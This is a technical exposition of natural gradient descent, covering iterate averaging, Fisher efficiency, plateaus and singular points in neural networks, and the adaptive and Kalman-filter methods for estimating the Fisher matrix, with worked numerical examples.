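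Suppose there is one parameter, the loss has curvature a, and the gradient noise has variance s. A small constant step ε gives each iterate a variance of about εs/(2a), and two iterates j steps apart have correlation (1 − εa)ʲ. Adding up these correlations shows that averaging k iterates reduces the variance as much as averaging about kεa/2 independent ones. Dividing the variance of one iterate by this number gives the variance of the average, s/(a²k), which does not depend on ε.

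For 10,000 flips of a fair coin, where a and s are both 4, the two step sizes from the earlier example compare as follows:

| Step size | Variance of one iterate | Iterates worth one independent estimate | Independent estimates in total | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 50 | 200 | 0.000025 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 500 | 20 | 0.000025 |

The Cramér-Rao bound is also 0.25/10,000 = 0.000025.

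### Which step sizes work

*Stochastic approximation with averaging of the iterates* (1993) sums up Polyak and Juditsky's result, "loosely speaking", as optimal convergence for any sequence of steps that goes to zero more slowly than 1/k. The calculation above explains this limit. If the steps shrink as k^(−γ), the last error eₖ is typically of size k^(−γ/2), so its contribution to the average, eₖ/(αₖk), is of size k^(γ/2 − 1). This is negligible next to the unavoidable error of size k^(−1/2) only if γ is less than 1. With steps of c/k, successive iterates are so strongly correlated that averaging them cannot remove the dependence on c.

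If the loss is not quadratic, γ also has to be greater than ½. The calculation then leaves out terms of the size of the squared error, k^(−γ). Averaging does not cancel these terms, so they have to shrink faster than k^(−1/2). Godichon-Baggioni, Lu and Portier (2025) likewise use an exponent between ½ and 1 for the parameter steps in *Online estimation of the inverse of the Hessian for stochastic optimization*.

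Within this range, neither the exponent nor the constant factor in the step size changes the limit. With 1/k steps, by contrast, a constant below half the right value makes convergence slower than 1/k. In 2011, Eric Moulines and Francis Bach proved bounds for any number of steps, which show that slower steps with averaging are also robust to a badly chosen constant before the limit.

A constant step (γ = 0) works for quadratic losses, but for other losses it leaves a bias that averaging can't remove. For example, suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten and the parameter is its log-odds. After each flip, ordinary gradient descent adds α(y − p) to the log-odds, where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and p is the current estimate of the probability of heads. With α = 0.1, the log-odds fluctuate with a variance of about 0.05. Because p is a curved function of the log-odds, their average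 settles about 0.02 too high, giving an estimate of 0.902 instead of 0.9. This bias equals the typical error of an efficient estimate after about 28,000 flips and dominates from then on.

### The noise and the starting point

The limiting covariance does not depend on the preconditioner, but the time it takes to get close to the limit does. Polyak and Juditsky's result does not separate the two contributions to the error, and Martens's analysis does, for a quadratic loss, a constant step α and gradient noise whose covariance is the same everywhere. In the final version of Martens's paper, from 2020, the excess loss of the averaged parameters is at most

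tr(H⁻¹Σ) / (2(k + 1)) + ‖H^(−1/2) B (θ₀ − θ*)‖² / (2(k + 1)²α²),

provided that α times the largest eigenvalue of B⁻¹H is less than 1. B is the identity matrix for plain gradient descent and F for natural gradient descent.

The first term comes from the noise. In a realizable problem it is n/(2(k + 1)) for any B, practically the same as for an efficient method. The 2014 version of the paper had a bound twice as large, which did not rule out that averaging needed twice as much data.

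The second term comes from the starting point and depends on the preconditioner. If B = H, the term is the starting excess loss divided by α²(k + 1)², and α can be almost 1. With plain gradient descent, α must be less than one over the largest curvature, while the starting error may lie in a direction where the curvature is small.

Without averaging, the starting error disappears much faster, because it shrinks exponentially under a constant step. But the noise then never falls below a floor of

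(α/4) tr( (B − αH/2)⁻¹ Σ ).

The two means with curvatures 100 and 1 illustrate both effects. Suppose the step size is 0.01, the largest that the steep direction allows, and the first guess is right in the steep direction and off by 1 in the flat direction, so the starting loss is 0.5. Without averaging, the floor is also about 0.5, because in the steep direction each step moves the estimate all the way to the latest measurement. The last iterate's loss is no better than the first guess's, however long training continues.

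With averaging, the noise term after k examples is about 1/k and the starting term is about 5,000/k². After 1,000 examples, the starting term is 0.005 and the noise term is 0.001. The two are equal at 5,000 examples, where the excess loss is twice that of an efficient method. The averaged method needs about 50,000 examples to get within 10% of an efficient method. If it used natural gradients with a step size close to 1, the starting term would be about 0.5/k² and would never exceed the noise term.

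The direction of the starting error matters a lot. If the first guess were off by 1 in the steep direction instead, the starting loss would be 50, a hundred times higher. Yet the starting term would be only 50/k², a hundred times lower, and the noise would dominate after 50 examples. An error takes longer to fade in a direction where the loss is nearly flat, so a high starting loss does not mean that the starting point will matter for long.

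### Wider spreads of curvature

Suppose the flat direction keeps its curvature of 1 and the other direction has curvature κ, so the step size has to be about 1/κ. The starting term is then κ²/(2k²), which equals the noise term when k = κ²/2. The second column of the table gives this value of k, and the third gives the number of steps it takes the starting error in an individual iterate to shrink a hundredfold.

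| Curvature ratio κ | Examples until the noise term catches up | Examples until an iterate has forgotten 99% of its starting error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 44 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 4,600 |
| 10,000 | 50,000,000 | 46,000 |

The second column grows with the square of κ, while the third grows only in proportion to κ. Most of the delay therefore comes from the averaging, because an equal-weighted average never drops the early iterates, which are far from the optimum. If the average in the original example leaves out the first 1,000 iterates, the excess loss after 5,000 examples is about 0.00025 instead of 0.0004. An efficient method would have reached 0.0002.

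Martens writes that, in practice, a moving average usually works much better than an equal-weighted one. Each step might keep 99% of the old average and add 1% of the new iterate, so the weight of early iterates decays exponentially. (For the first 100 steps, Martens's version is an ordinary average.) But the variance no longer goes to zero. In the example, the moving average has an excess loss of about 0.004 after 500 examples, compared with 0.021 for the equal-weighted average. It hardly improves after that, and the equal-weighted average overtakes it at about 1,300 examples.

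As a compromise, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues weight the k-th iterate by a power of ln(k + 1). If the power is 2, the 100th iterate counts 29% as much as the 5,000th. These weights change so slowly late in training that they do not affect the limiting covariance.

None of these schemes removes the effect shown in the table's third column. Plain gradient descent must still move along the flat direction in small steps before averaging is useful. In this example, the natural gradient estimate with steps of 1/k no longer depends on the starting point after a single measurement.

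### How far the analysis can be trusted

Martens's bound assumes a constant noise covariance, which holds for the two means but not for linear regression, where the noise grows with the error. Alexandre Défossez and Francis Bach studied linear regression in 2014 and, as Martens reports, found a noise term and a starting term of the same form as his. Their formula is an approximation for small steps and many examples. The agreement suggests that the split into two terms does not depend much on the noise model.

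Bounds of this kind can also be too loose to be informative. For a constant step, Martens quotes one by Nicolas Flammarion and Bach from 2015:

4α tr(Σ) + ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ((k + 1)α).

In the example with two means, the first part is about 4, which is eight times the starting loss, and it never shrinks. The bound is true, but it does not even show that the averaged parameters converge.

If the model is wrong, averaging still gives a noise term of tr(H⁻¹Σ)/(2k), the same as for an estimator that uses all the data at once. Martens cites Roy Frostig and colleagues, who examined in 2014 how a single pass over the data can compete with that estimator.

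Averaging also makes an estimated preconditioner less risky. Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues estimate the inverse Hessian alongside the parameters. The inverse Hessian A satisfies AH + HA = 2I, where H is the Hessian and I is the identity matrix. After each example, their method corrects its estimate of A according to how far this equation is from holding when that example's second derivatives are used for H. It multiplies those derivatives by a random vector to save computation. Each correction takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for inverting a matrix.

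Under their assumptions, which include a convex loss with a single minimum, the averaged parameters have the limiting covariance H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/k, the same as for averaged plain gradient descent. The reason for the extra work is that plain gradient descent can be very sensitive to curvatures of different scales, the problem shown in the table above.

### Averaging in neural networks

For a neural network, all of this describes at most the asymptotic regime. Earlier in training, the average of two good sets of parameters can be a bad one. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output equals the input. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but their average is (0, 0), which always outputs zero. Averaging makes sense only once the iterates stay in a region where the loss is shaped roughly like a single bowl.

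*Parallel training of DNNs with Natural Gradient and Parameter Averaging* (2014) describes how the speech-recognition toolkit Kaldi trains one network on several machines, each using different data. Every minute or two, Kaldi averages the machines' parameters and sends the result back to all of them. This averaging did not work very well by itself, but it worked well when combined with an approximate natural gradient, which also improved convergence substantially.

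This is an average across machines, not over time, so it does not test Polyak and Juditsky's theorem. But it suggests that averaging and preconditioning can complement each other in a real network, even though averaging makes preconditioning redundant in the limit.

### What remains of the case for natural gradients

Averaging requires one extra copy of the n parameters, while F has n² entries, or a trillion for a network with a million parameters. If Fisher efficiency in the limit were the only aim, averaged gradient descent would be the obvious choice, and Amari's theorem would be a poor reason to compute F.

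The better argument for natural gradients is that they get through the early phase faster. Martens suspects that the starting term often matters more in practice than the noise term, since training usually stops long before the noise dominates. Larger batches make this more likely, because they reduce the noise but not the starting error. When every step uses fresh examples, a slow start also wastes data. In the table, a plain gradient method with κ = 10,000 uses 46,000 examples mainly to get away from its first guess. On repeated passes over a fixed data set, the same delay mostly wastes computing time.

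The size of this benefit for a real network is much less certain than the limit. Martens leaves open when the early advantage over averaged gradient descent matters in practice, and whether it can be predicted from easily measured properties of the loss. The quadratic analysis cannot settle the question. Its bounds imply that the Hessian is always at least as good a preconditioner as F, but in practice the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals F for the usual losses, works better than the Hessian in neural networks. Martens attributes the discrepancy to the analysis's assumption that the curvature is the same everywhere. The practical advantage of F probably comes from the part of training when the curvature is still changing, which Amari's efficiency theorem does not cover.

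## From 1998: plateaus and parameters that data cannot identify

In 1998, Amari cautiously suggested that plateaus in the loss might disappear under natural gradients, or at least become less serious. *Adaptive Method of Realizing Natural Gradient Learning for Multilayer Perceptrons* (Amari et al., 2000) listed both avoiding plateaus and Fisher efficiency as known advantages of the method.

However, an algorithm can be Fisher-efficient without avoiding plateaus, and vice versa. Efficiency concerns the error once the parameters are close to the optimum, whereas plateaus occur on the way there. Averaged gradient descent, for example, is Fisher-efficient in the limit but has the same plateaus as plain gradient descent, because averaging does not change the path of the parameters. The claim about plateaus therefore needs separate evidence.

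### Students and teachers

Some of that evidence came the same year from Rattray, Saad and Amari (1998). In *Natural Gradient Descent for On-Line Learning*, they used methods from statistical physics to follow a two-layer network throughout training, and found that natural gradient descent beat plain gradient descent both early and late. Rattray and Saad give the full calculation in *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*.

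In their setting, a teacher network labels random inputs and a student network learns from the labels. Both are soft committee machines, which simply add up the outputs of their hidden units. The inputs are Gaussian, every example is new, and the student is trained using the exact F. When each input has very many components, the randomness of single examples averages out. The overlaps between the weight vectors are then enough to describe the state of training, and they follow differential equations that a computer can solve.

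The plateau in this problem comes from symmetry. Early in training, every student unit learns the same mixture of all the teacher's units, so the student's units are nearly interchangeable. The error stays level until small random differences between them have grown enough for each to specialize in a different teacher unit.

To compare the methods fairly, Rattray and Saad calculated the best step size for each method at every moment of training. With ten hidden units, the plateau was much shorter under natural gradients. The time needed to escape it grows as the square of the number of hidden units with natural gradients, and as the 8/3 power with plain gradient descent. With ten times as many hidden units, escape therefore takes 100 times as long with natural gradients and about 460 times as long with plain gradient descent.

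The difference was largest for a student with two hidden units and a teacher with one. In that case, natural gradient descent had no obvious plateau. Plain gradient descent performed much the same whether the teacher had one, two or three units, so its delay seems to come more from the student's symmetry than from the task's difficulty.

The plateau vanishes completely only in the limit of very small steps, which require more examples. At the best step sizes, fluctuations from single examples still produce a plateau, and its length grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

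With noisy labels, the late phase matches Amari's theorem. For noise of variance one, the excess loss approaches n/(2k), the value for an efficient method. The best step size eventually shrinks as 1/k, as the theorem requires, but it is unclear when that decay should begin. During the plateau, the best step size instead shrinks with the square of the number of hidden units.

Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, made the problem harder by giving the teacher two similar units. The smaller the angle κ between the teacher's two weight vectors, the closer the student comes to the point where its units coincide. With plain gradient descent, the length of the plateau grew roughly as 1/κ³. With natural gradients and small steps, there was almost no plateau at any angle they tried. Simulations with 1,000 inputs supported both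 results.

They also derived how fast the student's two units separate. Let λ be the small angle between them and α the step size. The rate of change of λ is

- c λ sin²κ for plain gradient descent, where c depends only weakly on κ;
- 2α tan²(κ/2) / λ for natural gradient descent.

Natural gradient descent separates the units faster the closer together they are, whereas plain gradient descent separates them more slowly. Solving the second equation for small angles shows that λ takes about r²/α units of time to grow from zero to a small fraction r of κ, where one unit of time is as many examples as there are inputs. The teacher's angle cancels out, so similar teacher units no longer cause a delay.

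F has no inverse at the point where the student's units coincide. Rattray and Saad, in *Transients and Asymptotics of Natural Gradient Learning*, note that this makes it unclear how to apply the usual analysis of plateaus, which starts from that point. Amari's theorem also excludes such points, but they are common in neural networks.

### How F loses its inverse

The simplest example is a network with one input x and one hidden unit:

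y = v tanh(wx) + noise,

where the noise has variance one. Write t for tanh(wx) and s for its slope, 1 − t². A small change in v changes the output by t times that change, and a small change in w changes it by v x s times that change. The entries of F are therefore

- E[t²] for v;
- v² E[x² s²] for w;
- v E[x t s] for the two together.

If v = 0, only the first entry remains. The hidden unit then has no effect on the output, so no amount of data can determine w. If w = 0 instead, the unit always outputs zero, and the data cannot determine v. Either way, F has no inverse, and the network is a singular model.

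F also becomes hard to use near these points. Suppose that w = 1 and that x is equally often 1 and 2. The Cramér-Rao bound on the variance of an estimate is then about 4.4/k for v, whatever the value of v, and about 34/(v²k) for w. Estimating w with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes at least 3,400 examples if v = 1, 340,000 if v = 0.1, and 34 million if v = 0.01.

Networks with several hidden units have another kind of singular point. Consider two hidden units with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, activation function φ, and output weights v₁ and v₂:

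y = v₁ φ(w₁·x) + v₂ φ(w₂·x) + noise.

If w₁ and w₂ both equal w, the output is (v₁ + v₂) φ(w·x) plus noise. It depends only on the sum of the output weights, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not change it.

F is zero in other directions too. With 100 inputs, the network has 202 parameters, but when the two units coincide, small changes in the parameters can alter the output in only 101 independent ways, through the total output weight and the 100 components of the shared weight vector. F is therefore zero in at least 101 directions. One of these is the exchange between v₁ and v₂. The other 100 move the weight vectors apart while keeping their weighted average fixed. This changes the output only in proportion to the square of the distance between them, so F is still zero in those directions.

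Some popular networks have Fisher matrices that are singular everywhere. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, whatever the weights are. Each hidden ReLU therefore adds a direction in which F is zero. A classifier with one output per class also has such a direction, because adding the same constant to every output does not change the probabilities.

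### Estimation at a singular point

At a singular point, the Cramér-Rao argument fails because the bound requires F⁻¹, which does not exist there. In their 2006 paper on singularities, Amari and colleagues add that the maximum likelihood estimator is not Gaussian, even with unlimited data. It can still recover the right input-output behaviour, but not a unique set of parameters.

In the one-unit network, the likelihood may have no maximum at finite parameter values. Suppose that v is really 0, so the labels are pure noise, and that half the inputs are 1 and half are 2. The model can match the average labels at both inputs only if the average at x = 2 is between one and two times the average at x = 1, because tanh(2w)/tanh(w) is close to 2 for small w and falls towards 1 as w grows. Noise produces such a ratio in only about 10% of data sets. In the other 90%, no finite v and w maximise the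 likelihood, which approaches its upper limit only as w goes to infinity, or as w goes to zero while v goes to infinity. These percentages do not depend on the number of examples.

Yet the fitted function is quite accurate. Its average excess loss is about 0.6/k, below the 1/k that the n/(2k) formula gives for two parameters. The extreme values of w add little loss because the fitted output at both inputs is close to zero.

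In other models, a singular point makes maximum likelihood less accurate. Amari, Park and Ozeki studied a Gaussian whose unknown mean lies on a cone in *Geometrical Singularities in the Neuromanifold of Multilayer Perceptrons*. In three dimensions, two parameters describe the mean: its distance from the apex and its angle around the cone. The angle has no effect at the apex. If the true mean is there and the cone's sides slope at 45 degrees, their formula implies an excess loss of 1.25/k, compared with 1/k for an ordinary two-parameter model. In high dimensions, the excess loss for the same slope is only about half the ordinary value.

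For larger networks, the training loss can also be misleading. In an ordinary model, twice the log-likelihood gained by fitting the parameters, compared with using the true ones, averages n, the number of parameters. Kenji Fukumizu showed in 2003 that in networks with redundant hidden units, under certain conditions, this gain grows with log k, where k is the number of training examples. The redundant units can be used in so many ways that the network can fit more of the noise as the amount of data increases.

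This matters for choosing the size of a network. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard tool for this, adds a penalty for each parameter to the training error. The penalty assumes that the estimates are Gaussian with covariance F⁻¹/k. This assumption is false if the network has more units than it needs. Amari and colleagues credit Katsuyuki Hagiwara and others with first noticing the problem in 1993, when they found that AIC worked poorly for choosing network sizes.

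If the true parameters are well away from any singular point, the classical theory still holds near them. The distance needed depends on the amount of data. In the one-unit network with w = 1, the standard error of v after 10,000 examples is at least 0.02, so a true value of v = 1 is about 50 standard errors from the singular point at v = 0. A true value of 0.01 is less than half a standard error away, so Gaussian approximations would be unreliable. Putting v = 0.01 ten standard errors from zero would take about 4.4 million examples.

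### How a singular region traps gradient descent

Singular points can slow training even when the optimum is far from them. Amari and colleagues simulated this on the cone, with the true mean at distance 1 from the apex and angle 0, and the starting estimate at distance 1.5 and angle 150 degrees. The starting point is nearly opposite the true mean, and the best distance at that angle is only 0.067. Plain gradient descent quickly moves the estimate towards this distance, close to the apex. The gradient with respect to the angle is proportional to the distance, so the angle then changes very slowly and the loss plateaus.

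For the angle, the Fisher information F is the square of the distance, so dividing by F makes the angle turn about 220 times faster at a distance of 0.067. In the simulation, natural gradient descent had no plateau.

Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018) worked out in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP* how, in a network with two hidden units, the region where the units coincide can attract the parameters and later release them. They describe the network by its total output weight v = v₁ + v₂, the weighted average of the two weight vectors, the difference u = w₂ − w₁, and the imbalance z = (v₂ − v₁)/v. The two output weights have the same sign if |z| is below 1 and opposite signs if it is above 1.

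Near u = 0, the total and the average change quickly, and the network soon becomes the best approximation that a single hidden unit can provide. After that, only u and z are left to change, and they change slowly. On average, u follows

du/dt = ½ α v (1 − z²) M u,

where α is the step size and M is the average of e φ″(w·x) x xᵀ. Here e is the remaining error, and φ″ is the second derivative of the activation function.

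When all the eigenvalues of vM are negative, which Amari and colleagues argue happens in many cases, u shrinks and the units merge while the output weights have the same sign, but u grows and the units separate if the weights have opposite signs. Once the units have merged, the average gradient no longer changes z. Random fluctuations then move z slowly along the merged region, producing a plateau, until |z| exceeds 1 and the parameters escape. Mathematicians call such a region a Milnor attractor, because it attracts a range of starting points even though parts of it repel. If vM has eigenvalues of both signs, the merged region is an ordinary saddle and does not trap the parameters in this way.

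The opposite signs matter because the output differs from that of a single unit roughly in proportion to (1 − z²)|u|². In the trapping case, the fit improves only if this quantity becomes negative, which is impossible while |z| is below 1. Gradient descent therefore shrinks u, which brings the quantity toward zero.

### Why natural gradients escape

A one-dimensional example shows how the methods differ. Suppose moving two equal units apart by u changes the output by u²g(x), for some function g, and that this change would improve the fit. The derivative of the output with respect to u is 2ug(x), so the average gradient of the loss is proportional to u, and F is 4u²E[g²]. Under plain gradient descent, u grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is very slow while u is small. Natural gradient descent divides the gradient by F, so u grows at a rate proportional to 1/u, and u² grows at a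 constant rate.

This is because the natural gradient does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If the parameter were τ = u² instead, the output would change by τg(x), and F would be E[g²], which is not zero. The natural gradient therefore behaves normally at τ = 0 in these coordinates, and it follows the same path in u as in τ.

Amari and colleagues apply a similar change of coordinates to the full two-unit network, with (1 − z²)|u|² as one of the new parameters. They find that natural gradient descent passes through the merged region at a finite speed instead of stopping there.

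Natural gradient descent also helps when one unit is enough for the task and the units should merge. Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari (2008) derived the path of learning for this case in *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*. Natural gradient descent converged quickly to the true parameters, while plain gradient descent was extremely slow. In the 2018 analysis, u shrinks at a rate of order u³ under plain gradient descent, so the excess loss eventually falls as 1/t² in time t, and each hundredfold reduction multiplies the total training time by ten. With natural gradients, the excess loss falls exponentially, so each hundredfold reduction takes the same additional time.

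An optimum near a singular point can slow learning as much as one at a singular point. *Learning dynamics of neural networks with singularity* (2004) describes a "quasi-plateau" in two-layer networks trained with plain gradient descent, which is sometimes worse than an ordinary plateau. Convergence was slowest when the optimum was near a singularity. With natural gradients, neither kind of plateau appeared, and singularities hardly affected the speed of convergence.

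Most of these calculations follow the average path with very small steps, which hides a practical problem. If u is 0.001, a step proportional to 1/u can go far outside the region where the approximation holds. The coordinate argument does not help, because it is exact only for infinitely small steps. Dividing by F also magnifies the noise in each gradient. This is probably part of why Rattray and Saad still found plateaus at realistic step sizes.

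### Larger networks

These regions do not trap every large network, or deep learning would be much harder than it is. One explanation, from the 2018 paper by Amari and colleagues, is that a second output is usually enough to remove the trap.

With one output, the best single-unit approximation leaves no average force that separates two merged units. With two outputs, it only makes the average forces on the shared weight vector sum to zero, so one output may pull the vector one way while the other pulls equally hard the opposite way. If the first output gives most of its weight to one hidden unit and the second gives most to the other, these forces pull the units apart, and the parameters move through the merged region without stopping. The separating forces cancel only in special cases, such as when every output divides its weight between the two units in the same proportion. Adding only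 hidden units does not have this effect.

A simulation with 1,000 inputs and two hidden units partly supported this. With one output, the hidden units had very similar weights for about the first 2,000 steps, and the loss plateaued. With two outputs, the units never became more alike, as predicted, but the plateau was only slightly milder.

Amari and colleagues attribute the remaining plateaus to ordinary saddle points with very small curvature, which are common in high dimensions. They write that natural gradients eliminate these plateaus too, but their proofs cover only the singular regions. Singularities are thus a weaker reason to use natural gradients in large networks than in the small ones where researchers first studied them.

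The analysis also assumes Gaussian inputs and a smooth activation function. Amari and colleagues say it does not apply to ReLUs, whose slope changes abruptly at zero. For networks with several outputs, they assume the average weight vector has already settled, although it need not change faster than u.

### Fewer effective parameters

For prediction, a singular point can be an advantage. Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of many parameter settings, weighted by how plausible each setting is given the data. In 2001, Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to analyse its accuracy in singular models. For a realizable problem, the average excess loss approaches

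λ / k,

where λ now denotes the learning coefficient. If the prior distribution gives positive density to the true parameters, λ is at most n/2. In an ordinary model it equals n/2, which gives the familiar n/(2k).

The coefficient λ describes how much of the parameter space is nearly correct. As ε approaches 0, the volume of the parameter settings whose KL divergence from the truth is less than ε shrinks as ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. In an ordinary model, these settings fill an n-dimensional ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(n/2).

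A single hidden unit with 100 inputs has 101 parameters. If its true output weight v is zero, almost any input weights are nearly correct as long as |v| is less than a multiple of √ε. The volume of nearly correct parameters is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is ½ and the excess loss is 0.5/k instead of 50.5/k.

In their 2001 paper, Amari and colleagues calculated the same 0.5/k directly for a unit whose weight vector has a known length, assuming a uniform prior. With the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of F, the advantage disappeared and the excess loss was n/(2k). The Jeffreys prior gives zero density to the singular point, so Watanabe's limit of n/2 does not automatically apply to it. Amari and colleagues warn that one should choose priors for singular models very carefully.

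λ can rarely be calculated exactly for a real network. In 2025, Edmund Lau and colleagues published a method that estimates a local version of λ by sampling parameters near those of a trained network. They applied it to image and language models, and to linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

Watanabe's result shows that n/(2k) is not always the best achievable loss when a network has more units than it needs. But the result is about averaging over many parameter settings. Natural gradient descent produces only one setting, so a small λ does not mean that it predicts as well as averaging does.

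### What the pseudo-inverse can repair

If F has no inverse, the pseudo-inverse F⁺ can replace F⁻¹. F⁺ inverts F along the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and maps the other eigenvectors to zero.

Using F⁺ loses nothing in directions that never affect the predictions. If Fd = 0 for a direction d, then dᵀFd, the average squared slope of the log-likelihood along d, is also zero. So for every label the model can produce, the gradient has no component along d for F⁺ to discard. Of the many steps that change the predictions in the same way to first order, F⁺ gives the shortest.

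Efficiency also holds in a modified form if the rank r of F (the number of independent directions in which it is not zero) is constant near the optimum. One can then describe the model locally with r parameters and apply the theorem to those, which gives an excess loss of r/(2k). An Elo system with 1,000 players would have an excess loss of 999/(2k), because the data determine only the differences between ratings. The extra directions in ReLU networks are usually harmless for the same reason.

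The pseudo-inverse does not help where the rank of F changes. In the one-unit network with w = 1, the entry of F⁺ for w is zero when v = 0 but about 34 million when v = 0.001, where F is invertible again. Amari's proof treats F as nearly constant around the optimum, which is impossible if the optimum is at v = 0. F⁺ also cannot recover w when v = 0, because the labels contain no information about it.

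When two units have merged, F is zero in the directions that would separate them, so F⁺ leaves them together even though separating them might lower the loss. Training from random weights almost never reaches the merged point exactly. Near it, F is invertible, so F⁺ equals F⁻¹ and the steps are as large and noisy as before. Treating small eigenvalues as zero would prevent those steps, but it would also remove the movement that separates the units. Damping, which adds a multiple of the identity to F, keeps that movement but makes it proportional to u again when u is small, so the units separate slowly, as they do under plain gradient descent.

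## From 2000: learning the Fisher matrix from the same data

Even when F has an inverse, natural gradient descent has to compute it. Amari's proof assumes the exact F, which for a network usually requires a pass over the full training set at every step.

Martens considers this a serious challenge to the claim that natural gradient descent makes optimal use of its data. The theorem compares the estimate after k steps with the best possible estimate from k examples, but a method that computes F from the full training set has used many more than k inputs. Martens adds that estimating F from small batches often works well in practice, but Fisher efficiency then probably no longer holds.

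The extra inputs do not lower the Cramér-Rao bound. F depends on the inputs but not on the observed labels, and unlabeled inputs contain no information about θ if their distribution does not depend on θ. The open question is whether a method given only k examples can reach the bound when it must use them to estimate both the n parameters and the roughly n²/2 distinct entries of F.

### The adaptive method

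In 2000, Amari et al. proposed estimating the inverse of F directly during training. For a network with a single output f and Gaussian noise of variance one, F is the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the inputs. After each example, the estimate F̂ moves a small fraction ε of the way towards that example's contribution:

F̂ ← (1 − ε) F̂ + ε ∇f ∇fᵀ.

Inverting F̂ from scratch would take on the order of n³ operations. But the new term has rank one, so the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one. With v = F̂⁻¹∇f,

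F̂⁻¹ ← [ F̂⁻¹ − ε vvᵀ / (1 − ε + ε ∇fᵀv) ] / (1 − ε).

This takes on the order of n² operations, or about a million instead of a billion for a network with 1,000 parameters. For small ε, Amari et al. simplified the update to

F̂⁻¹ ← (1 + ε) F̂⁻¹ − ε vvᵀ.

The full formula keeps the inverse positive definite, so the average step always points downhill. The simplified formula keeps it positive definite only while ε∇fᵀv is less than 1 + ε. When F̂ is accurate, ∇fᵀv averages n, so ε must be well below 1/n. With 1,000 parameters, F̂ must average over at least several thousand examples.

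The method worked very well in the simulations of Amari et al., but Inoue, Park and Okada (2004) noted in *Dynamics of the Adaptive Natural Gradient Descent Method for Soft Committee Machines* that nobody had yet quantified its performance. They analysed the simplified version using the student and teacher networks that Rattray and Saad had used for the exact natural gradient.

Each input changes both the parameters and F̂, so the two are statistically dependent. Inoue and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their theory by using separate inputs for the two updates. The theory agreed with simulations, including cases where learning failed. The adaptive method generally performed as well as exact natural gradient descent.

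Their equations also show how quickly the method learns F. When there are many inputs, the estimated inverse A follows

dA/dt = ρ (A − AFA),

where ρ is ε times the number of inputs, and one unit of time is as many examples as there are inputs. Suppose that A starts as the identity matrix and F stays constant. In a direction where F is 100, 1/A comes within a factor of two of F after 0.7/ρ units of time. Where F is 0.01, it takes 4.6/ρ. The method therefore discovers the flattest directions last, although these are the directions in which plain gradient descent most needs help.

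### A Kalman filter for the parameters

Ollivier (2017) proved in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* that a version of this method is identical to the extended Kalman filter, a standard engineering algorithm. A Kalman filter estimates a hidden quantity, such as the position of a spacecraft, from noisy measurements. It keeps a best guess and a covariance matrix P for the uncertainty of that guess, and updates both after each measurement. The extended Kalman filter handles nonlinear measurements by approximating them as linear around the current guess.

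In Ollivier's version, the hidden quantity is the network's parameters, which stay fixed while the examples come in. If Fₖ is the Fisher information for the k-th input at the current parameters, the filter's updates are

Pₖ⁻¹ = Pₖ₋₁⁻¹ + Fₖ and θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − Pₖgₖ.

Now define F̂ₖ as Pₖ⁻¹/(k + 1). The same updates become

F̂ₖ = (k/(k + 1)) F̂ₖ₋₁ + Fₖ/(k + 1) and θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − F̂ₖ⁻¹gₖ/(k + 1).

This is natural gradient descent with a running estimate of F, where both ε and the step size are 1/(k + 1). The two algorithms agree at every step if each step updates F̂ before the parameters. The result holds for any network trained with squared error or cross-entropy, among other losses.

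The equivalence gives the settings of natural gradient descent a statistical meaning. The initial F̂ acts as a prior on the parameters, and with steps of 1/(k + k₀), that prior has the weight of k₀ examples. A constant step size shrinks the weight of every old example by a fixed percentage at each step, so the filter gradually forgets old data. Ollivier notes that forgetting can help early on, since 1/k steps are optimal only near the optimum and often too slow elsewhere.

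For a classifier, Fₖ is an average over the possible labels, which can require a separate backward pass for each output. Using only the observed label, as in the empirical Fisher, or one label drawn from the model takes less computation. Ollivier warns that people often confuse these two methods, although only the drawn label gives an unbiased estimate of F.

The extended Kalman filter is exact for linear models but approximate for nonlinear ones, so the equivalence does not prove efficiency in general.

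### Linear regression: the exact batch solution

Suppose that y = θᵀx plus noise of variance one. Then gₖ is −xₖ(yₖ − xₖᵀθₖ₋₁) and Fₖ is xₖxₖᵀ. Write Sₖ for Pₖ⁻¹, which is S₀ plus the sum of the xxᵀ matrices so far. Multiplying the parameter update by Sₖ gives

Sₖθₖ = Sₖθₖ₋₁ + xₖ(yₖ − xₖᵀθₖ₋₁) = Sₖ₋₁θₖ₋₁ + xₖyₖ.

Each example therefore just adds xₖyₖ to the right-hand side, and after k examples

Sₖθₖ = S₀θ₀ + x₁y₁ + … + xₖyₖ.

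If S₀ is negligible, this is the equation for the least-squares fit to all k examples, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate. The algorithm is known as recursive least squares. It uses each example once, stores none of them and estimates F along the way, yet it fits the parameters as accurately as a method that keeps all the data.

For example, suppose a model's only parameter is its slope, and the data points are (1, 2) and (2, 3). After the first point, the estimate is 2 and S is 1. The second point raises S to 5. The model predicted 4 instead of 3, so the estimate changes by 2 × (−1)/5, to 1.6. Least squares on both points gives (2 + 6)/5, which is also 1.6.

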